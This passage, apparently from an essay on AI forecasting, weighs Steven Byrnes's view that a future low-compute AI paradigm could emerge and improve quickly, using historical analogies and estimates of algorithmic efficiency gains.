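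Byrnes favors the first view, citing his estimate that learning algorithms have improved only modestly since the transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction. He doesn't consider this strong evidence about a future paradigm. If he is right, AI researchers might also have little left to gain from improving the algorithms behind language models, which would weaken the feedback loop until somebody found a new approach.

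The usual reply is that new methods have started weak and needed long refinement. The first aeroplanes could not come close to crossing the Atlantic, and researchers worked on neural networks for decades before AlexNet. If the next paradigm develops in the same way, people will see its early versions, and competing companies will have time to invest in it. A defender of Byrnes can answer that progress in neural networks mostly had to wait for more data and faster chips, which his proposed paradigm would not need. This is hard to settle from history because methods, data and hardware improved together.

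The gain of about 20-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small training runs is a rough guide to progress when compute stays low. It supports the view that early versions leave a lot of room for improvement. But if a mature version of Byrnes's paradigm needed as little compute as he expects, many laboratories might still be able to afford to train a first version that needed 20 times as much.
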